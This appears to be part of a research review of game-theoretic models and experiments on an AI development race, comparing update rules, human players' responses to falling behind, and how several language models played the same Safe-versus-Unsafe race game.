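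Companies probably experiment less with safety than the students did with their choices. A student who tried something new risked a few cents, but a company would have to retrain staff, delay products or accept a risk of disaster. Companies can also plan their changes, which is neither random exploration nor copying.

### Do developers learn from averages or from survivors?

Developers in the base model compare average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster. An Unsafe developer that would earn 77 per round if it survived counts as earning 30.8 at a disaster risk of 0.6. A rival would need to have seen many races, including ones that ended in disaster, to know this figure.

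If developers can't see ruined companies and compare themselves only with survivors, the disaster risk doesn't affect the comparison. An Unsafe survivor earns 152.4 or 77 per round, depending on its rival, while a Safe developer earns 51 or 0.6. Unsafe therefore looks better at every risk below 100%, and Safe is never risk-dominant.

In a less extreme case, developers see disasters as well as successes but judge a rival by its latest race. If they always copy the better earner, the threshold falls to a disaster risk of 0.50. An Unsafe developer earns more than any Safe one unless it has a disaster, in which case it earns less, so Unsafe wins a comparison with probability 1 − p. The size of the speed gain is again irrelevant, because the margin of the win doesn't affect who gets copied. Above the threshold, Safe spreads from any mixed start, without a tipping point.

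The same disaster risk of 0.6 can favour Unsafe if developers know the averages, Safe if they judge by single results, and Unsafe if they see only survivors. Which of these assumptions best describes AI companies is unclear. A public catastrophe would get far more attention than a quiet success, but a company may be able to hide a smaller accident, and outsiders may not know whether unsafe development caused the accident.

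### Rules other than copying a better earner

Biologists often use other rules for how strategies spread, and the choice of rule can affect whether cooperation survives. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) compared three rules on networks where each player has k neighbours and a cooperator gives up some payoff to benefit a neighbour.

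- Under *death–birth* updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with better odds for those that earn more. Selection favours cooperation if the benefit is more than k times the cost.
- Under *imitation* updating, a random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with better odds for whichever strategy earns more. The benefit must be more than k + 2 times the cost.
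- Under *birth–death* updating, a successful player produces an offspring that replaces a random neighbour. Selection never favours cooperation.

If every developer can interact with every other, the three update rules give almost the same results. The conditions for networks assume a large population and weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on which strategies spread.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, extend the analysis to other games and show that the pairwise rule used in the AI race models behaves like birth–death updating. They explain the differences between update rules by two effects. A strategy benefits from earning high payoffs against itself, because players with the same strategy tend to be neighbours. It can also benefit from giving its direct competitors low payoffs, an effect they call spite. Birth–death updating weights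 these effects equally, whereas death–birth updating gives the first k + 1 times as much weight as the second, where k is the number of neighbours each player has.

For the short race with four rivals per developer, their results imply these thresholds.

| Update rule | Safe is favoured if p is above |
|---|---|
| Pairwise copying or birth–death | 0.78 |
| Imitation | 0.73 |
| Death–birth | 0.70 |

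The update rule therefore matters less for the AI race than for cooperation in general. Two Safe developers gain from being neighbours, but an Unsafe developer still takes an entire prize from each Safe rival. The differences shrink further as the number of rivals grows. The first row is also consistent with Cimpeanu and colleagues' finding that moving the race to a square lattice changed hardly anything, although they used much stronger imitation than this theory assumes.

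#### Learning without copying

Developers might also follow introspection dynamics, in which a player compares its payoff with what another strategy would have earned it in the same situation. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* argues that this is more natural than imitation when one player's best strategy would not suit another, for example when players have different partners. Introspection would also suit developers with different speeds, since a slow developer could consider its own prospects instead of copying a faster rival.

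For two equally fast developers, the threshold stays at 0.78 under introspection, because both developers are Safe more often than both are Unsafe exactly when Safe is risk-dominant. But the developers no longer get stuck. At a disaster risk of 0.8 and a response strength of 0.1, both are Safe 55% of the time and both are Unsafe 31% of the time. When both are Unsafe, a developer that reconsiders switches to Safe about one time in five, even though it earns less by switching. Only two developers need to change, whereas under imitation in a population of 100, Safe has to spread through dozens of developers while it is still the worse choice.

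A developer could instead compare its payoff with a target and try something else if it falls short. According to *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, rules of this kind give similar predictions for many population structures, perhaps because they don't depend on others' payoffs. In the dilemma zone, such a rule would lead developers in an all-Unsafe population to try switching. At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers with a target of 50 per round would be satisfied if all were Safe, when they earn 51, and dissatisfied if all were Unsafe, when they average 30.8. But a developer that was the only one to switch to Safe would earn even less and would soon want to switch again.

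Experiments give some support to update rules without copying. In Traulsen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiment with students, copying the most successful neighbour accounted for 62% of choices at the start and more later. The chance of switching rose with the neighbour's advantage, as the Fermi rule assumes, and the fitted imitation strength was 1.2 for payoffs in euros. But defectors changed strategy less readily than cooperators, and even students surrounded by cooperators chose to cooperate less than half the time. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and concluded that the way these players revised their strategies does not promote cooperation in social networks.

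*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) tested several update rules against experimental results and found that only reinforcement learning reproduced all the results. A player that learns this way repeats what has worked for it and needs no information about others' earnings. If AI companies learn mainly from their own experience, a company could remain Unsafe for years because it has not yet had a disaster.

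### Which results survive?

Unsafe remains favoured at a disaster risk of 0.4 after each single change in the table below. At a risk of 0.6, several changes reverse the result. Combining changes can weaken the result much further. If developers count payoffs per race and also divide the prize by speed, Safe is risk-dominant at disaster risks above 0.18.

The table includes the case in which a surviving rival gets the prize after a disaster, which makes the dilemma zone almost disappear. "Favoured" means risk-dominant. For the rules that don't use risk dominance, it means more common in the long run or able to spread from an even split.

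| Assumption | All-Safe pays more if p is above | Safe is favoured if p is above | Does a larger speed gain help Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, short race | 0.33 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Payoff per race | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Surviving rival inherits the prize | 0.58 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Disaster also costs both racers as much as the prize | 0.14 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Disaster costs all developers, or the public, that much | 0.14 | 0.78 | Yes |
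| Prize divided by speed | 0.33 | 0.45 | Yes, far more than before |
| Weaker imitation, two strategies | 0.33 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Five developers instead of 100 | 0.33 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Frequent exploration, two strategies | 0.33 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Frequent exploration, three strategies, weak imitation | 0.33 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Copying single results | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| Copying visible survivors | 0.33 | Never | No |
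| Death–birth updating, four rivals | 0.33 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Introspection, two developers | 0.33 | 0.78 | Yes |

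## What do people and language models do when they fall behind?

People who fall behind in an experimental AI race play Unsafe more often in some situations and less often in others. This result is weaker than the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper, "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment", suggests. In their data, the opponent's last move predicts a person's next choice better than who is ahead does. Pham and colleagues tested language models in the same race, and the models varied too much to show a common response to falling behind.

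### Two predictions that failed

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, 340 people completed an online race in pairs, each playing a company that wanted technological supremacy. A Safe choice moved a player one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were those of a long race in the base model. Each player earned 1 if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split them. After every round, both players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

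Only players who finished first or tied risked a disaster, in which they would lose everything. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who finished first after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's choices in the race to reflect their taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by asking each person to pick one of six gambles. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people in both groups played Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in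 the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group afterwards, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups is just significant (p = 0.049). One figure caption reverses this difference, but the table of rates and the regressions both show that Unsafe play was most common at 10%. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the three groups don't differ significantly.

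### The opponent's last move and the player's position

The findings about opponents and position come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The opponent's last action is the strongest predictor. When the player's own last choice was Safe, its coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002). If such a player would otherwise be equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raises the chance of an Unsafe reply from 50% to 65%.

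The main coefficient for position is −0.296 per step ahead (p = 0.048). It applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and in that case players who are further behind play Unsafe more. If the player's own last choice was Unsafe, the coefficient changes by +0.466, which is enough to make it positive. The next table adds up the published coefficients for all four combinations of the players' previous choices.

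| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Effect of each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if it is 50% when level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

People who have just played Safe are therefore more likely to play Unsafe when they are behind, while people who have just played Unsafe are less likely to play it again. Since people chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, the second pattern probably covers more decisions than the first, which is the one in the paper's title.

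The position effect also depends on how the regression is specified. If the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). If the regression uses a single position effect for all four cases, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly at the 5% level. All the regressions leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

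The result for opponents is more robust, but it also depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a different regression that gives each pair its own overall level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the opponent's last action has a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). The player's own last action is the strongest predictor, and people who had just played Unsafe while their opponent played Safe were less likely to play Unsafe again. Part of the difference between the methods may arise because two people who provoke each other throughout a race raise their pair's overall level of Unsafe play, and the regression treats that increase as a feature of the pair rather than as a response to the opponent.

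The estimates could also understate the effect of falling behind. A player's lead in this race is half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe choices. People who like playing Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead, which makes leaders look reckless even if everyone plays Unsafe more when behind. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this distortion, which may be why the position effect is significant only with that control. The experiment didn't assign head starts at random, so the data can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a person there.

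Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and reproduced the main coefficients to within 0.002, so the arithmetic isn't in doubt. They also sorted people into four rough types. About half opened aggressively and then tended to match their opponent, 39% started cautiously, and only 5.6% mainly tried to catch up. The sorting is noisy, but it too suggests that matching the opponent describes people's behaviour better than reacting to falling behind does.

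### What a player who is behind has to lose

Fernández Domingos and Han say the effect of position is consistent with a fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, disasters don't affect losers, so a player who stays behind can play Unsafe without any risk.

The table gives a new calculation of the average number of points a player gains by choosing Unsafe instead of Safe in the last round. In this example, eight rounds are over, the ninth will certainly be the last, and the opponent is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe. The player has earned 12 points so far and played Unsafe in four rounds.

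| Position before the last round | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | +0.1 | −6.6 | −10.6 |
| Half a step ahead | +24.0 | +11.7 | +4.4 |
| Level | +47.8 | +30.1 | +19.4 |
| Half a step behind | +24.6 | +15.7 | +10.3 |
| One step behind | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a player who cares only about money should play Safe when one step ahead and Unsafe when one step behind. The leader has already secured the prize, and playing Unsafe would only put it at risk, while the player behind earns an extra 1.4 points from the market by playing Unsafe.

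The rule that spares the loser from disasters explains only a small part of this difference. If losers faced the same disaster draw as winners, a player one step behind would gain 0.1 points from playing Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60%, instead of 1.4. The gap between the leader's and the laggard's incentives would shrink by about a sixth at a maximum risk of either 60% or 90%. Most of the gap exists because the leader has about 113 points to lose, including the prize, and the laggard has about 13.

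Over a whole race, the exemption matters much more. If the maximum risk is 90% and both players choose Unsafe in every round, they tie, and each earns 6.8 points on average after allowing for disasters. Against the same opponent, a player who starts Safe and then copies the opponent finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, with no risk. If losers could have disasters, that player would average only 3.3. A participant who understood the rules might therefore fall behind on purpose and play Unsafe from then on, without trying to catch up.

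These incentives alone could explain the direction of the effect in the title, but the published regressions can't show whether they do. If they do, position should have a much weaker effect in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, where a player one step ahead and a player one step behind have almost the same incentive. But the regressions combine all three groups. They also fit a straight line to position, whereas the incentive to play Unsafe is greatest when the players are level and smaller when a player is ahead or behind.

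The incentives don't explain why the effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. Habit explains it more easily, since people who often play Unsafe are usually ahead.

### Other contests

Models of contests between players who look ahead also predict that those who fall behind will take risks. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), two competitors choose between a safe move and a risky one. The follower takes the risky move however low its return, because only luck can close the gap, and drops out if the leader gets too far ahead. The leader takes the risky move if its return is high, avoids it if its return is low, and in between takes it only when the follower is close to giving up. Participants in the AI race, by contrast, couldn't drop out and kept earning market income however far behind they were.

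Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that among professionals competing for large rewards, those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those further down the ranking took less. This suggests that a small gap encourages risk-taking more than a large one, much as in the last-round calculation, where Unsafe play is worth far more to a player half a step behind than to one a full step behind.

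Other studies differ on whether leaders or followers take more risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews several of them. In one laboratory experiment on investment, followers preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, and leaders preferred the opposite. But a study of mutual fund managers found that leading managers took more risk when they faced interim reviews, and trailing ones took less.

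People who fall behind often slow down when speed costs money. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people race to a patent by paying for research in each round. The experimenters assigned the starting positions, so some players began behind. Tied players invested the most, leaders less, and followers the least. In an earlier patent race experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't have the effect theory predicted.

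In the AI race experiment, going faster costs players nothing and even raises their income. A company that tries to catch up by skipping safety tests may be in the same position. But a company that needs more chips and staff to catch up has to pay for its speed, as players do in the patent races, and might give up instead.

### A model with a strategy that opens Unsafe

Many participants played Unsafe in the first round and later responded to their opponent's actions. The base model has no such strategy, so Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that keeps the base model's three strategies and adds a fourth, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe. This strategy, which is easier to remember as "Unsafe opener", plays Unsafe first and then copies the opponent's last action.

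The Unsafe opener beats Always Safe by gaining half a step in the first round and then playing Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, its disaster risk is only 10% and it averages about 99 points, while two Always Safe players would get 59 each. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium in this model at any of the three risk levels.

Two Unsafe openers never play Safe, because each keeps copying the other's Unsafe move. If an Unsafe opener meets a Conditionally Safe player, one plays Unsafe while the other plays Safe, and they swap moves each round.

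Fernández Domingos and Han find that, when imitation is strong, the leading strategy changes twice as the maximum risk rises. Always Unsafe leads below about 20%, the Unsafe opener between 20% and 60%, and Conditionally Safe above 60%. The first change hardly affects behaviour, but the second almost eliminates Unsafe play. The second change depends on the rule that spares losers from disasters. A new calculation shows that if losers faced the same risk as winners, an all-Unsafe population would still be stable at a maximum risk of 90%.

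People did not behave this way. The table compares their choices with the model's predictions that Pham and colleagues report for strong imitation, and with what the four strategies would produce if payoffs did not affect which ones spread.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe play predicted with strong imitation | Unsafe play if payoffs have no influence | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 50% | 64% |
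| 60% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% | 56% |

The 50% in the third column is a new calculation. It follows from symmetry, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns Always Safe into Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe into the Unsafe opener, so neither action has an advantage.

To bring the model closer to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han set the exploration rate at 5% and found that an imitation strength of 0.01 fitted best, compared with 2 in the predictions above. At that strength, whether a player copies another is nearly random. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, with more Unsafe play at 10% risk than at the two higher risks. But it does so by making payoffs matter much less, and three group medians are a weak test of a model with an adjustable imitation strength.

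The experiment can't test the copying rule, because each person played one race against one opponent and saw nobody else's results, so there was no successful stranger to imitate. The model might describe how people had learned to behave in similar situations before the experiment, but not anything that happened during it. The model also can't be used to test the claim about falling behind, because its strategies ignore position, although Fernández Domingos and Han treat its two copying strategies as rough substitutes for one that responds to position.

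### Do language models understand the race?

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race game: two small models from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemini Flash line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They argue that a model's choices are weak evidence about strategy unless the model can follow the game, so they first tested whether the models understood it.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules and every question about the payoffs of a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race from its history only 37% of the time, and correctly updated the state after another round only 22% of the time. It was right 17% of the time about expected payoffs, which a player needs to weigh a prize against a disaster. Giving it the result of the relevant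 calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%.

These failures are a good reason for caution about small models. The test doesn't show whether the seven models in the main comparison would also fail, and larger models might do much better.

#### Position in two-player races

Pham and colleagues trained a separate program on each model's choices, and another on the human participants' choices, to predict the next choice from five facts: the player's last action, the opponent's last action, the player's position, the maximum risk and the round number. They then measured how much the predictions relied on each fact. The table gives the shares for position and the opponent's last action, and how often each player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

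| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of position | Weight of opponent's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices followed a different pattern. The opponent's last action was the best predictor of people's choices but almost no help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that resembled people in how heavily predictions of its choices relied on the opponent, and it played Unsafe less than half as often as people did.

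Some of the weights are misleading. Position has the largest weight for GPT-5-nano, but that model plays Safe so consistently that the program did no better than chance at telling its rare Unsafe choices from its Safe ones. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, the weight on its opponent's last move mostly reflects the risk level, not a response to the opponent. The weights also don't show whether being behind makes a model play Unsafe more or less.

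#### Position in larger races

In races among three to five players, Pham and colleagues compared how the two OpenAI models played when they were in the lead, in the middle and in last place. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or as willing to take risks. These are the rates of Unsafe play for GPT-5-nano.

| Description of the executive | Leading | In the middle | Last |
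|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Willing to take risks | 63% | 54% | 50% |

GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more when it was behind if it was given no description of an executive, but more when it was ahead if the executive was described as moderate or risk-taking. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the distortion in the human data, arises because players that have often chosen Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead.

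The apparent catch-up effect without a description has a similar problem. Players who tie for first place count as leaders, so everyone leads in the first round and continues to lead as long as everyone plays Safe. A player can be last only if its rivals have already played Unsafe more often than it has. GPT-5-nano could therefore be reacting to unsafe rivals rather than to its own position.

Position in the race had little effect on how often GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe. Without a description of an executive, it did so 84% of the time when leading and 87% when in last place. Describing a cautious executive lowered the rate to about 3% or less in every position, and describing a risk-taking one raised it to at least 99%.

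Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the language models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The base model would lead us to expect more Unsafe play in larger groups, but this is a poor test of it because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size, and the payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of players.

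#### Choices that depend on the wording

Pham and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as evidence of strategy, because changes that leave the game the same can alter what a model does. When they presented the race to a Qwen model as a story about technology, it never played Unsafe at any of the three risk levels. When they used other stories with identical rules, it played Unsafe up to about 33% of the time.

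In another version of the races, the letters P and Q replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". When P stood for Safe, six of the stories changed choices by up to 34 percentage points compared with a version without a story, but when Q stood for Safe, the stories made no difference. Which letter meant Safe should not matter to a player weighing speed against disaster. In the comprehension test for these races, the model updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time.

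The descriptions of executives had an even larger effect. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested at all six levels of risk-taking, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. But among people, the taste for risk they showed before the race had almost no correlation with how often they played Unsafe. The results of a simulated AI race between language models may therefore reflect the prompts more than the pressures of competition.
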